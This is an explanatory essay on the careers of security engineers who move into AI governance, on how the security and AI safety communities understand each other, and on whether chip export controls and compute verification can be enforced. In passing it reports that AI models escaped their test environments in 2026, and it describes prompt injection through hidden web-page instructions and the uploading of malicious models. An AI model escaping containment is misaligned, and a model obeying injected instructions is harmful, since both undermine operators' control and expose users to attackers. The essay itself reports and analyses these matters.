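Lawyers may get more in return for the pay they give up than engineers do. Schneier says major law firms expect all partners to have done some public-interest work, so the experience helps a lawyer's career. He wanted technology companies to give staff sabbaticals for such work and then value what they had learned. An engineer who expects no credit for two years at a think tank has to count slower promotion afterwards as part of what they give up.

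A corporate lawyer who joins the ACLU also gets to work for a cause that the law firm may not have served. A security engineer at a frontier lab may feel that their current job already serves AI safety. Anthropic looks for "passion for AI safety" in its security engineers and pays them to protect model weights, a problem RAND's researchers also write about. Such an engineer would give up at least 18% of base salary to join RAND, and usually far more, for a smaller change of purpose than the lawyer's. The move is more appealing to an engineer who distrusts the labs or thinks someone outside them has to check their work.

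## Does policy work count in a security career?

Schneier wrote in his 2019 essay *Technology and Policymakers* that no law firm looks down on a lawyer who takes two years out for public-interest work. Security careers mostly don't work that way. Security engineers earn standing through technical results that other specialists can check, and a job at an AI governance organization may produce few of them. Nobody appears to have tracked security engineers through policy jobs and afterwards, so the evidence on their later careers consists of job notices, guidance for hiring committees and testimony.

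### Papers and tenure

Academic security researchers compete to publish at four conferences: USENIX Security, IEEE Security and Privacy (S&P), ACM CCS and NDSS. Reviewers there reject about five of every six papers. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026), a study of research ethics at these conferences, treats them as representative of the whole research community.

| Conference in 2025 | Submissions | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
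|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | 2,385 | 407 | 17.1% |
| NDSS | 1,311 | 211 | 16.1% |
| IEEE S&P (first cycle only) | 739 | 106 | 14.3% |
| ACM CCS | 2,278 | 316 | 13.9% |

These figures come from Tulane University's *Publications*, which lists papers with their acceptance rates. The NDSS row matches the official count in *NDSS'25 Statistics* (Okhravi and Pöpper, 2025).

An author can submit a rejected paper to another conference, so the odds of eventual acceptance are better than the table suggests. If each attempt had an independent 16% chance, a paper sent out four times would have about an even chance of acceptance (1 − 0.84⁴ ≈ 0.50). The actual odds depend on how good the paper is. But four rounds of review could easily take up more than a year of a two-year policy job.

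Conference rankings give no credit for a think tank report, and researchers seem to respond strongly to a conference's rank. Submissions to NDSS rose from 694 in 2024 to 1,311 in 2025. Pöpper, who co-chaired the program, wrote in an NDSS commentary that she could only speculate about the reasons, but that Chinese rankings had just moved the conference into their top tier and many more Chinese authors had submitted.

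Many policy questions are also outside the conferences' scope. USENIX warned in its call for papers for 2026 that the chairs may reject a paper without full review if it has no clear application to the security or privacy of computing systems. A study of whether a chip can report a false location would meet that requirement, but a memo on how to word an export rule probably would not.

Hiring and tenure committees mostly reward the same things. In *Bridging Boundaries*, Menking, Elswah and colleagues (2025) draw on their own experience of researching online abuse to compare careers in universities, companies, governments and nonprofits. They write that universities judge researchers by publications, citations and grants, and that careers depend largely on impact within the academy even where tenure discussions cover "broader impact". Palissery (2026), a science policy fellow writing for the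 American Academy of Arts and Sciences, likewise finds that promotion and tenure systems often appear misaligned with the public good. Neither work is specifically about security departments.

The Computing Research Association, which represents computing departments and labs in North America, wants committees to consider a broader range of work. Its *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* (2025) lists open-source software, datasets, benchmarks and even law briefs among the high-impact ways to share research. A professor who built a test of AI hacking skill for a government institute could cite that list in a promotion case. Swarthmore College's computer science department sends the guidance to the college's tenure committee, according to its *CS Department Tenure Guidelines*, although the same guidelines call conferences the typical premier venue.

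Computer scientists have changed the rules for promotion and tenure before. In 1999 the CRA had to argue, in *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure*, against judging them by journal articles alone. Conference papers now count, and policy work might eventually count too, but a researcher who comes up for tenure in three years can't rely on that.

### Vulnerabilities, bounties and talks

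Most security engineers are not academics and may never submit a paper to USENIX. Many build a reputation by finding flaws. A flaw in a widely used product usually gets a public CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, which the finder can list on a résumé. Companies also pay bug bounties to outsiders who report flaws in their products. Engineers present their best attacks at conferences such as Black Hat and DEF CON, and some write free tools that other engineers rely on.

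Employers look for specific achievements when hiring security engineers. Anthropic's listing for *Offensive Security Research Engineer, Safeguards*, which a job board first recorded in March 2026, says strong candidates may have published papers, spoken at "Defcon, Blackhat, CCC, or related venues" (CCC is a German hacker congress), reported CVEs, won bug bounties or contributed to open-source projects. These are optional, but Anthropic does expect at least three years of offensive security work, such as breaking into systems for clients or hunting for vulnerabilities.

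Anthropic sets a higher bar for hardware specialists. *Offensive Hardware Security Engineer, Platform Security* (2026) lists at least eight years in systems security and five or more first-author talks at top security conferences among its preferred qualifications. The job includes auditing attestation systems, which give cryptographic proof of what a machine is running. Compute verification depends on the same skill, so a think tank hiring someone to assess it may be trying to recruit engineers who still need two or three more talks to reach five.

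Two notices from one lab can't represent the whole industry. A bank hiring someone to run its defenses, for example, may never ask about CVEs. Promotion inside a company also works differently from reputation outside it. Menking and colleagues write that companies reward researchers for work that advances the business, which they may measure by new product features, user growth or revenue. A policy memo written at another organization doesn't improve those measures either.

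### The résumé after two years

Policy staff write memos, briefings, reports and drafts of standards. According to Menking and colleagues, government employers judge success by whether policymakers use the evidence, while nonprofits judge it by media coverage and grants. These achievements are harder to verify than a CVE, where anyone can look up who found the vulnerability. A paragraph in a bill may have had a dozen contributors, and an official who changes course after a private briefing rarely says so in public.

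Suppose an engineer has worked in firmware security for six years and given one first-author talk in each of the last three. After two more years in the same job at the same pace, they would have eight years and five talks, enough to meet both of Anthropic's preferences. If they spend those two years writing policy memos instead, they may still have only six years and three talks that count when they apply. They could meet the minimum requirements, where Anthropic asks for a record of hands-on auditing without specifying a number of years. They would be at a disadvantage only against applicants who had stayed in technical work, but those are the likely competition.

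Some skills that a policy job teaches also appear in the same notices. Anthropic wants its hardware specialist to maintain threat models and communicate well, and it wants the Safeguards engineer to bring clarity to ambiguous technical problems. Two years of explaining attacks to congressional staff would be good practice for both roles. But these skills are hard to prove on a résumé, because nearly every applicant claims to communicate well.

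A standards draft is probably the most useful policy document for an engineer returning to industry, because it has named authors and technical content, and a future employer may have to comply with it. Work at CAISI could be the hardest to show, even though it is more technical, because the center had stopped publishing its research by November.

The effect on technical skill depends on the job. An engineer who tests models at CAISI or Palisade Research attacks systems every week and may learn more about AI than former colleagues do. One who only writes will lose technical skill, and the field now changes a lot in two years. In its July 2026 hardware job notice, Anthropic already prefers applicants who have used language models to automate security assessments. An engineer who gave up hands-on work in mid-2024 would have missed most of the shift to such automation. 80,000 Hours warns that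 even work on AI security may not stay relevant for long, because AI changes quickly.

The job market is encouraging for security engineers who want to return to industry after policy work, provided they have real AI security experience. Advertisements for AI security engineers more than tripled over the past year. 80,000 Hours says that people who do well in their first AI security job will find their skills in demand, and that reputations spread quickly in such a small field. Those reputations may not extend much beyond it, however. A hiring manager at a cloud company may never have heard of IAPS and wouldn't know what a senior researcher there does.

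Some technologists expect public-interest work to bring low pay or poor job prospects. When Schneier called for more technologists to do such work, one reader, commenting as Clive Robinson, replied that they would have to come forward "for little or no reward or future employment prospects". Another, Alan Yoder, thought Schneier had explained the whole problem by conceding that the work would never match a technology firm's pay. Neither described a policy job of their own, but even a mistaken belief about career prospects could keep engineers from applying.

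### Working without other security engineers

80,000 Hours lists isolation among the main drawbacks of AI security work. Colleagues may not know security, so it helps to be comfortable working alone "without much feedback".

Reviewers for NDSS, an academic security conference, wrote 3,629 reviews of 1,311 submissions in 2025, almost three per paper, so even authors whose papers were rejected usually heard from a few specialists. Each reviewer had to write more than 20 reviews, and Pöpper saw signs of fatigue, so not all the reviews were careful. By contrast, a think tank's only security engineer could publish a report on chip security that no other security engineer has read. If the report contains a mistake, an engineer at Nvidia may be the first to notice, after a congressional office has already used the report.

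Isolation from other security engineers could also make it harder to leave for a security job. Security employers want references to tell them whether a candidate is technically good, and a manager trained in economics or law can't say much about that. Engineers also can't easily tell whether their own skills have slipped if none of their colleagues are better at security work.

The problem is less serious in some places than others. According to 80,000 Hours, organizations in the field often coauthor papers or even share offices, and London and the San Francisco Bay Area have frequent events. It compares the culture to open source, with public discussion and Slack channels that span organizations. An engineer at a technical nonprofit in Berkeley may have plenty of peers nearby, while the only security specialist at a remote think tank, in a city without such a community, would have to find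 them online.

Schneier described a different kind of isolation in 2019, when he wrote that the few policy jobs open to technologists tended to be underfunded and "in environments where technologists are unappreciated". An engineer can have technically able colleagues and still be left out of the meetings where policy is decided. Schneier knows both professions well, but his remark is one person's judgment and predates most of today's AI governance jobs.

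### Governance problems at security conferences

Engineers who want to keep publishing can choose policy problems that are also good research problems. One example is auditing the use of data in AI models. Regulators and copyright owners want to know whether a company trained a model on data it had no right to use, and CCS published *A General Framework for Data-Use Auditing of ML Models* by Huang, Gong and Reiter in 2024 and *Anonymity Unveiled* by Chen and Pattabiraman in 2025.

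These conferences also publish papers without an attack or an algorithm. Kalu, Singla and colleagues (2025) published an interview study at USENIX Security on software signing, which lets users check who produced a piece of software. Many regulations and standards recommend it, yet adoption remains low, so the researchers asked people in industry how they use it and what gets in the way. A similar study of why data center operators resist location checks would suit a governance organization.

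AI was the most common topic among both accepted and rejected papers at NDSS in 2025, though Pöpper notes that its acceptance rate was not the highest. Trustworthy computing, which is closer to compute verification, had the second-highest acceptance rate of any topic. An engineer who can break a proposed verification scheme might therefore get a paper that helps a career in either security or AI governance.

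Security engineers may get less credit for building defenses than for finding attacks. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) reviews surveys of the field and finds that attack papers often outnumber defense papers and win more public reward, while reviewers often hold defenses to a higher standard of robustness and realism. It adds that publication metrics poorly capture engineering, deployment, maintenance and adoption. AI governance needs a lot of this work.

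The conferences' expectations have changed. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* reports that ethics was largely absent from their papers into the late 2000s, but that ethics-related terms appeared in 22.3% of accepted papers by 2024. USENIX Security made an ethics section mandatory in 2025. But authors add these sections to technical papers, so the change doesn't mean reviewers would accept a policy analysis on its own.

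Practitioner events have more room for policy. DEF CON runs a policy program alongside its technical talks, and in 2019 the RSA Conference, a large industry event, hosted a public-interest technology track organized by Schneier. Anthropic's Safeguards notice doesn't specify that a DEF CON talk has to be technical. But a manager hiring someone to find vulnerabilities would probably be more impressed by a new attack than by a panel on regulation.

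### People who came out ahead

Working in policy can help some careers. Schneier became known as a cryptographer and later taught cybersecurity policy at the Harvard Kennedy School, which he says had begun hiring technologists who focus on policy. Lorrie Cranor, a professor of security and privacy at Carnegie Mellon, served as chief technologist of the US Federal Trade Commission in 2016 and later became director of the university's security institute. Elswah, who co-wrote *Bridging Boundaries*, went from a fellowship at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, to a lectureship at the University of Exeter.

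Elswah's lectureship is in digital media governance, so a policy fellowship was relevant to it. Schneier and Cranor were already well known in security before they took these posts, and Cranor was a professor who could return to her university. An engineer with six years of experience and three conference talks has neither advantage, and would depend much more on what the next employer thinks of two years at a think tank.

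## Do the two communities mean the same thing by security?

The two communities often mean different things by security. A corporate security engineer usually means protecting an employer from attackers. People in AI governance may mean protecting a country from a rival with a stolen model, or protecting everyone from an AI system that nobody can control. Booth (2026) reported in October that the two communities were clashing over how to keep AI under control and who decides whether it is safe (*AI Safety and Cybersecurity Should Be Allies. Instead, They're at Odds*). Nobody appears to have surveyed security engineers about these differences. The evidence comes mostly from individuals who know both groups, and some of them work for companies that sell security training.

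### Threat models

Companies pay security staff mainly to prevent data breaches, failed audits and ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand money. The possible damage to the company limits what it will spend on prevention.

Jarrah, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, discussed the security of AI startups with the head of security at a large technology company. The executive suggested that AI labs buy cyber insurance. Jarrah objected that insurance wouldn't stop a foreign state from using a stolen language model to brainwash its citizens. The executive first answered that nobody could sue the lab over that anyway, but then agreed. Jarrah thought the executive was unused to considering risks beyond a company's success and survival, rather than callous.

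The advice makes sense as a business calculation. Suppose a lab has a 2% chance each year of losing its weights, and the theft would cost it $1 billion. The lab's expected loss is $20 million a year, so a defense that costs $100 million a year is a waste of money for the lab even if it works perfectly. If the theft would also do $20 billion of damage to other people, the total expected loss is $420 million a year, and the same defense is well worth its price. Insurance would cover the lab's $1 billion loss but not the damage to other people.

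Jarrah adds that many companies and security professionals explicitly don't try to defend against states. *The Industry That Fights Governments for a Living Won't Fight This One*, a 2026 essay by someone with nearly two decades in the field, instead describes security professionals as routinely training to defend against state hacking groups. Both could be right, since a company can watch for a state's known methods without promising to keep that state out.

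Stifel recalls in *Securing the Frontier* that after the release of ChatGPT, many in the cybersecurity community were most concerned about the security of the AI labs and their models. Stifel works at a think tank, the Institute for Security and Technology, so these people may have been closer to policy than a typical corporate security team.

The two groups probably differ most over loss of control, when an AI system acts outside the limits its operators set. Security engineers commonly ask for a proof of concept, a working demonstration of an attack, before they take a flaw seriously. For years, people who worried about loss of control could offer them arguments and laboratory experiments, but no break-in. Then in 2026 models escaped from their test environments, and mainstream security bodies took up the subject. In *Delineating AI Security and Cybersecurity*, a Center for Internet Security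 podcast episode, the hosts and the chief of research at SANS discussed how these escapes are starting to separate the two fields.

### Farlow's account

Harriet Farlow has written the fullest account of the gap. In 2023 she was acting technical director of the AI hub at the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, and also founded Mileva Security Labs, which teaches security professionals about AI. She told UNSW BusinessThink in *Harriet Farlow’s AI cybersecurity journey to startup leadership* that she was asking people to care about something they had never heard of, and that "the only evidence for this was classified".

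In *AI security has finally become an AI safety concern*, Farlow (2026) distinguishes three meanings of "AI security": defending AI systems against attack, using AI to attack or defend other systems, and keeping other countries from stealing the labs' models. Farlow works mostly on the first. She finds that effective altruists interested in AI security usually mean preventing theft, above all by China.

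Preventing theft from companies such as OpenAI would leave many current attacks untouched. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page that an AI assistant will read and obey, which is one form of prompt injection. Attackers can also upload a free model that runs malicious code on the computers of people who install it. Engineers can usually patch a flaw in ordinary software, but if a model will reveal private data to someone who asks in the right way, the company may have to retrain it, change its standing instructions or accept the risk.

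Farlow's complaint applies less to government testers than to groups that focus on theft. CAISI's Agent Security team, for example, works on hijacked agents and poisoned training data, which is close to her own field.

Farlow has written that when she asks security professionals what AI security means, they don't mention loss of control or catastrophe. In her view, they don't reject these concerns, but they aren't paid to work on them. Her main evidence comes from a paid course that Mileva runs for corporate security teams. Mileva markets the course on compliance and employability, though the lessons also cover AI safety. Students train a model, build a system around it and see what happens when someone manipulates it. She reports that by the end they invariably say that AI safety risks alarm them and that somebody should act.

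Students telling their teacher that the course convinced them is weak evidence about the profession. Farlow gives no figures on how many changed their minds, and alarm at the end of a course doesn't show that anyone changed jobs. She also has a commercial interest in the diagnosis, because if security professionals stay away since nobody has explained AI risk in their own terms, companies should buy courses like hers. Farlow acknowledges that her experience may be biased.

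She submitted both accounts to LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish, and its automated filter rejected them. The notice cites the forum's rule against text that a language model has written, co-written or edited. It doesn't address her argument, and such filters can make mistakes. But the rejection probably meant few of the people she criticized checked what she wrote.

Another practitioner, who has 15 years in security and works at a software company, partly agrees with her in *Don't just aim for frontier labs* (2026). The author had read about AI risk since the 2010s and by 2021 believed useful safety work had to happen at a lab, but published incidents changed their mind. Boeing and Airbus build aircraft, but airlines still need their own safety staff because many hazards arise in operation. Similarly, a bank that connects an AI agent to customer accounts creates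 risks the lab can't see.

This argument complicates Farlow's explanation. The author knows the case for working on catastrophic risk and accepts that the risk is significant, but still gives weight to present harms. An engineer with the same view might stay at a bank because they think they can do more for AI safety there, and a better translation of AI risk into security vocabulary would not change their mind.

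Security testers may also dislike the kind of judgment that AI safety requires. In *From Security to Safety*, a talk at the NorthSec 2025 conference, Miller called safety "a fundamentally normative issue" and said that testers used to fairly objective processes can find the change uncomfortable. A tester can establish whether it is possible to read another customer's files, but whether a chatbot should explain how a poison works depends partly on what people ought to be free to know.

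Miller, who works for the training company OffSec, nonetheless thinks testers are well placed to work on AI safety because they have a history of acting on ethical grounds. The discomfort should matter less in work such as preventing the theft of model weights or detecting faked chip locations, where an attack still either succeeds or fails.

### Vocabulary, conferences and reading

Some ordinary security terms have a second meaning in AI governance.

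| Term | Usual meaning in corporate security | Common meaning in AI governance |
|---|---|---|
| AI security | Securing the AI tools a company uses, or using AI to attack and defend networks | Protecting frontier models from theft, and sometimes people from AI systems |
| Control | A safeguard, such as a firewall or a password rule | Preventing an AI system from subverting its operators |
| Compliance | Meeting laws, standards and customers' requirements | Whether a lab or country keeps to a rule or treaty |

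Such a misunderstanding can do more harm in a job notice than in conversation, where two people can quickly clear it up. An engineer who sees an opening in "AI control" might assume it is an audit job and skip it, even if the work is trying to break containment systems.

The two groups also have few occasions to meet. According to Farlow, security professionals learn from specialist blogs, YouTube channels and the community-run BSides conferences, and seldom from LessWrong or 80,000 Hours. They may not have come across AI governance, rather than be avoiding it, since most of what they find when they look up AI security is about protecting companies' own systems.

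One attempt to bring the groups together was the Existential InfoSec Forum, a half-day event in August 2023. Effective altruist funders paid for it, and Anthropic's head of security spoke there. But its name would mostly appeal to people who already worry about human extinction. A talk at BSides on how to fake a chip's location would reach more engineers who have never thought about AI treaties.

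### AI marketing

Vendors have sold security teams one supposedly revolutionary AI product after another for more than a decade. Farlow says many of these products brought only marginal improvements, and that security professionals tell her they have "AI burnout". As a result, she writes, some now think of AI as either overhyped software or something out of *The Terminator*.

This weariness fits ISC2's May survey, in which most respondents said AI advice had gone wrong at their organizations. But people who are disappointed with a tool may still take the risks of later models seriously, and an unreliable system with access to a company's network is itself a reason to worry.

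Skepticism about AI's hacking ability has been out of date since Mythos, but skepticism about the labs' motives is harder to dispel. *Don't just aim for frontier labs* argues that labs benefit enormously when the public focuses on catastrophic risk and pays less attention to the harm their products do now. An engineer who agrees may hear a think tank's warning about superintelligence as free advertising for the labs.

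### Hacker culture and central authority

Many people in security grew up with hacker culture, whose members distrusted authority and believed technology could get around powerful institutions. *The Industry That Fights Governments for a Living Won't Fight This One* traces the profession to this culture and to the cypherpunks, activists who built encryption tools to protect against government surveillance.

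Many AI governance proposals would give central authorities more power, for example by letting a government decide who may train a large model or by requiring chips to report their location. Farlow compares this trend with the "crypto wars" of the 1990s, when governments wanted special access to encrypted messages so they could keep listening to suspects. Security experts objected that criminals and foreign spies could use the same backdoor. An engineer who remembers that dispute may see a location-reporting chip as another backdoor, apart from any technical doubts about whether it would work.

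Distrust of authority is at best a partial explanation, because many security engineers work for intelligence agencies and defense contractors. According to the essay, the security community also generally liked CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, largely because its leaders spent years building ties with security professionals and appearing at their events. The profession's politics also vary. At DEF CON, anarchists who admire open source mix with people who treat gun rights as a matter of cybersecurity.

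A habit of discretion may be a bigger obstacle to policy work. Security professionals keep flaws secret until someone has fixed them and share intelligence only with people they trust. According to the essay, this has made any public political statement feel like a breach of professional norms. In 2025, after President Trump ordered the Justice Department to investigate Chris Krebs, a former head of CISA, an open letter defending Krebs gathered about 730 signatures, roughly one for every 7,000 people in the global security workforce. That ratio overstates their reluctance to speak out, because most of them live outside the United States and many may never have seen the letter. Still, a think tank that wants its researchers to become well-known experts is asking for publicity that many security engineers have learned to avoid.

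### Effective altruism's networks

Much of the money in AI governance comes from funders with ties to effective altruism. In December 2023, VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* reported that Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, had given $100 million to CSET and more than $15 million to RAND that year. It also described strong ties between the movement and the researchers behind RAND's work on model weights. One of them, Sella Nevo, replied that effective altruists had until recently been among the main groups working on AI safety and security, so anyone with long experience in the field had probably dealt with them.

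The effective altruism movement also tried to train its own security engineers. In 2019 Zabel and Muehlhauser suggested that people retrain in security, and they had effective altruists in mind. By 2023 Anthropic's head of security was running a book club for people who considered themselves aligned with the movement, on the grounds that "EA needs more skilled infosec folk".

Some employers still recruit through these channels. Sequent, in Berkeley, advertised on the movement's *Opportunities Board* for a security engineer to protect systems used in AI alignment research. A security engineer at a hospital is unlikely to look for work on that board.

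Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how personal networks affect AI safety research. Alex Altair, who had recently vetted applicants for a small research team, said it was much easier to take on someone already known than a stranger. METR, which tests frontier models, hired people who had worked at Coefficient Giving, 80,000 Hours and another funder linked to the movement. Many researchers skip academic conferences and publish on LessWrong, partly because even a fast conference takes about three months. Joining the Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot, requires "significant trust" from existing members, and a job in AI alignment isn't enough.

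According to Transformer, speed has drawbacks because a small community can mistake agreement among friends for truth, and some of its members rediscover methods that outsiders already know. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, so it had some reason to avoid criticizing this community, which makes the criticism more credible. But the article is about AI safety researchers and contains no evidence on how many security engineers the networks exclude.

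Age could be part of the problem. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which effective altruists were 32 years old on average. Jarrah notes that the engineers who can defend against states tend to be senior, while effective altruists tend to be early or midway through their careers. An employer who hires through friends will therefore meet few hardware specialists with 20 years of experience, even if nobody means to keep them out.

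### Do security people object to the movement?

There is little evidence that the two communities mean the same thing by security. The closest case is from March 2024, when VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign. They objected to the potential appointment of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher with ties to effective altruism, to the institute that became CAISI, reportedly because they feared his views would compromise its objectivity.

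The story about NIST staff unhappy with Christiano's expected appointment, which later went ahead, relied on at least two anonymous sources and didn't mention whether any of the unhappy staff worked in security. In *NIST staffers revolt against expected appointment*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader pointed out that as few as two people might be threatening to quit. Another thought the report was more likely than not broadly correct.

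Farlow felt "ideologically aligned in many ways" with effective altruists, but she was frustrated that they didn't count her kind of security as AI safety work. They considered it too short-term and too focused on existing systems. Her account suggests that the disagreement was about which problems matter, not about ideology, and an engineer could run into it without having any opinion of effective altruism.

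Association with effective altruism may have become a greater liability since then. In September 2026 the Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has attacked the movement by name. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said organizations linked to the movement belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for tougher AI rules. An engineer who hopes to return to a defense contractor might now hesitate to join a think tank with that reputation, although no such case appears to be on record.

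Another critic, Williams (2026), argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruists are too entangled with AI companies and too willing to let AI take charge of the future. This criticism could put off engineers who are drawn to governance organizations because they distrust the labs.

80,000 Hours, which likens the field's culture to open source, says that people don't have to take part in the community and can stop thinking about work when they go home. Its list of useful skills doesn't include a commitment to effective altruism.

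The list includes a focus on catastrophic risks, and IAPS also looks for people who can reason about them. An engineer can get such a job without having heard of effective altruism, but will probably have to take seriously the dangers effective altruists worry about.

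## Why do many security experts doubt that AI rules can be enforced?

Security experts make three main objections: others can use a control built for governments, a determined state will get past any affordable defense, and policy proposals depend on trust that experience doesn't justify. These experts have written much less about enforcing AI rules than about government access to encrypted messages, which they have debated in public for about 30 years, so the encryption dispute is the best guide to their reasoning. It can't show how many of them doubt AI rules, and there seems to be no poll of their views.

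### Controls that other people can use

In 1993 the US government introduced the Clipper chip, an encryption device with a government master key. It was an early form of key escrow, in which someone keeps copies of the keys that unlock people's messages and gives them to the police when the law allows. In 1997 a group of security experts concluded that nobody yet knew how to build such a system at scale. Every version needed keys that were extremely sensitive but always available. A dishonest employee could leak them, or hackers could steal them from a careless agency.

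Governments gave up on key escrow in 2000. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015) write in *Keys under doormats* that the main reasons were pressure from industry during the dot-com boom and resistance from some US allies, though they think the findings of a 1997 study, which most of them had worked on, also helped. They came together again because James Comey, then director of the FBI, and David Cameron, then Britain's prime minister, wanted access to encrypted data.

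Abelson and colleagues warned that companies would have to abandon good practices, such as deleting a key right after its use. Access features would also make software more complex and therefore more prone to flaws. The features would be harder to test because police would mostly use them in secret. Anyone who stole the police's keys would be able to read everything the police could. Chinese agents had already broken into Google's database of surveillance targets, presumably to find out whom the US was watching.

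The Internet Society reported strong support for the paper from the people who build and run the internet. Schneier wrote in 2019 that almost every cryptographer and computer security expert was on this side of the dispute, but he isn't neutral, since he is one of the paper's 15 authors. He also conceded that police access has some security benefit, though he said it would inevitably give others access too.

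Nvidia applied the argument to AI chips in August 2025. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that a kill switch, which lets someone disable a chip remotely, would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". He cited the Clipper chip as a precedent and compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. He did not object to optional software that the customer controls.

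Nvidia also had commercial reasons to publish the statement, though Reber could still be right about the security risk. US lawmakers had introduced the Chip Security Act that May, and according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*, the bill left room for later measures such as remote kill switches. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reported that Nvidia released the statement in English and Chinese, a week after Chinese regulators had summoned its executives over possible tracking features in its H20 chips.

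How far the Clipper precedent applies depends on what an intruder could do with the control.

| Control | What a government gets | What an intruder with the same access gets |
|---|---|---|
| Key escrow | Suspects' messages | Everyone's messages |
| Remote kill switch | The power to disable smuggled chips | The power to disable any chip with the switch |
| Location check | The rough location of exported chips | A rough map of those chips |
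| On-site inspection | A count of the chips in a building | The inspectors' records |

The objection is very strong against kill switches, because an intruder who could disable chips in many countries at once might do more damage than smuggling does. It is much weaker against location checks, since a rough map of data centers is useful to a spy but doesn't let anyone read data or stop a computer. The warning about complexity still applies to location checks, because any new code in a chip's firmware may contain flaws.

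### A determined state

Some security professionals believe that no affordable amount of spending will keep out the best-funded intelligence agencies. They say anyone who needs that much protection should not put the secret on a computer. Chaver lists cost and human persuasion among the reasons people give for thinking the security problem can't be solved. She calls such views reasonable but still urges more engineers to work on the problem.

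OpenAI and Anthropic are still well short of RAND's top security level, so the labs have not shown these skeptics to be wrong. But the two companies' ratings reflect only what they have built so far, not what a lab could achieve if a government funded or required its defenses.

The objection also applies more strongly to preventing theft than to checking a treaty, because a thief needs to copy the weights only once. A country that secretly trains a large model has to hide thousands of chips for months, and a mistake at any point could expose it.

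Suppose a smuggling network needs 20 shipments of chips, and a location check has a 20% chance of catching each one. If the chances are independent, all 20 shipments get through with probability

0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.012,

or about 1%. The check misses four shipments out of five, yet it almost always exposes the network. But the chances may not be independent. If there is an 80% chance that the smugglers have a method that works every time, all 20 shipments get through with a probability of at least 80%. Using several unrelated kinds of check would help, because one method is less likely to get past all of them.

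Delay can be useful too. The SL5 Task Force's proposed limit on outgoing data would not make theft impossible, but it would give a lab more time to notice it. Detection and delay help only if someone is willing to act, so a treaty partner gains little from discovering a violation if it does nothing in response.

The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 calls only for "reliable verification" of whether a chip has gone to a forbidden country, "to the maximum extent practicable" (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). A security engineer and a policy analyst could agree on every technical fact about a location check and still disagree about whether it works. The engineer may conclude that it fails because China's intelligence services could get around it, while the analyst may conclude that it works because it would make smuggling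 slower and more expensive.

### Misplaced trust

A proposal for enforcing AI rules may depend on a chip reporting accurately, a data center owner being honest, or attackers never learning how the mechanism works. Cryptographers, by contrast, expect a good system to stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

Vague proposals make such assumptions hard to find. Comey said in 2014 that the FBI wanted to use "the front door" with clear legal guidance, but an engineer cannot test that description. Abelson and colleagues had to guess at the technical requirements before they could analyze them. They recommended that anyone who proposes such a rule first publish concrete requirements, so that outsiders can look for weaknesses and hidden costs.

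The Chip Security Act only partly meets that standard. It would allow several methods, including inspections, companies' attestations of where their chips are, and signals that chips send when they come online. Attestations help little unless companies are honest or fear an audit. Inspections don't require anyone to trust the chip, but inspectors need access to the building. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits. She thinks they should be random or at very short notice, as in nuclear inspections. The Commerce Department would choose the method, so engineers can't yet know which design they would have to test.

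Industry has given conflicting accounts of whether chip tracking would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could track its chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to the magazine. Both Foster and the association have an interest in the dispute, because he wants the bill to pass and its members sell the chips.

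Three security companies, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, wrote to congressional leaders in support of the bill, according to a Chinese-language report by Sputnik (2026), a Russian state outlet citing NBC. They develop location technology and acknowledged that they would benefit. The companies' positions on feasibility have so far mostly matched their commercial interests, so published tests by engineers with no stake in the outcome would be more useful.

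### Checks between states

Defenders of compute verification can reply that it differs from surveillance such as key escrow, which would have let governments read the messages of people who had not agreed to it. Countries would agree to the checks under a treaty, and each could examine the equipment before accepting it. The checks could also be limited to large data centers, whereas Abelson and colleagues worried about a system that hundreds of thousands of software developers would have to adopt and test.

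The reply is less convincing for US export rules. The US sets those rules alone, and foreign customers must accept them or do without the chips. Chinese regulators treated possible tracking in Nvidia's H20 chip as a threat, even though Nvidia denied that the chip had any.

An agreement between governments would not remove the technical problem either, because each side would suspect equipment the other had designed. It also would not settle who else may demand access. Abelson and colleagues asked whether a British developer whose messaging app has Chinese users would have to let China's police read the messages. Similarly, if the United States can require chips to report their location, other countries may demand reports from the chips within their borders.

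### How chip location checks reached Congress

Chip location verification seems to contradict the belief that governments and companies ignore such proposals. According to Chaver, IAPS was the first to promote the idea publicly, President Trump's AI Action Plan later mentioned it, and Nvidia then developed it as a feature.

The plan, published in July 2025, directs the administration to explore location verification. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that supports the Chip Security Act, says Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, confirmed that this work was under way. In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and could indicate which country the chips are in. Nvidia would not say whether the software could prevent smuggling.

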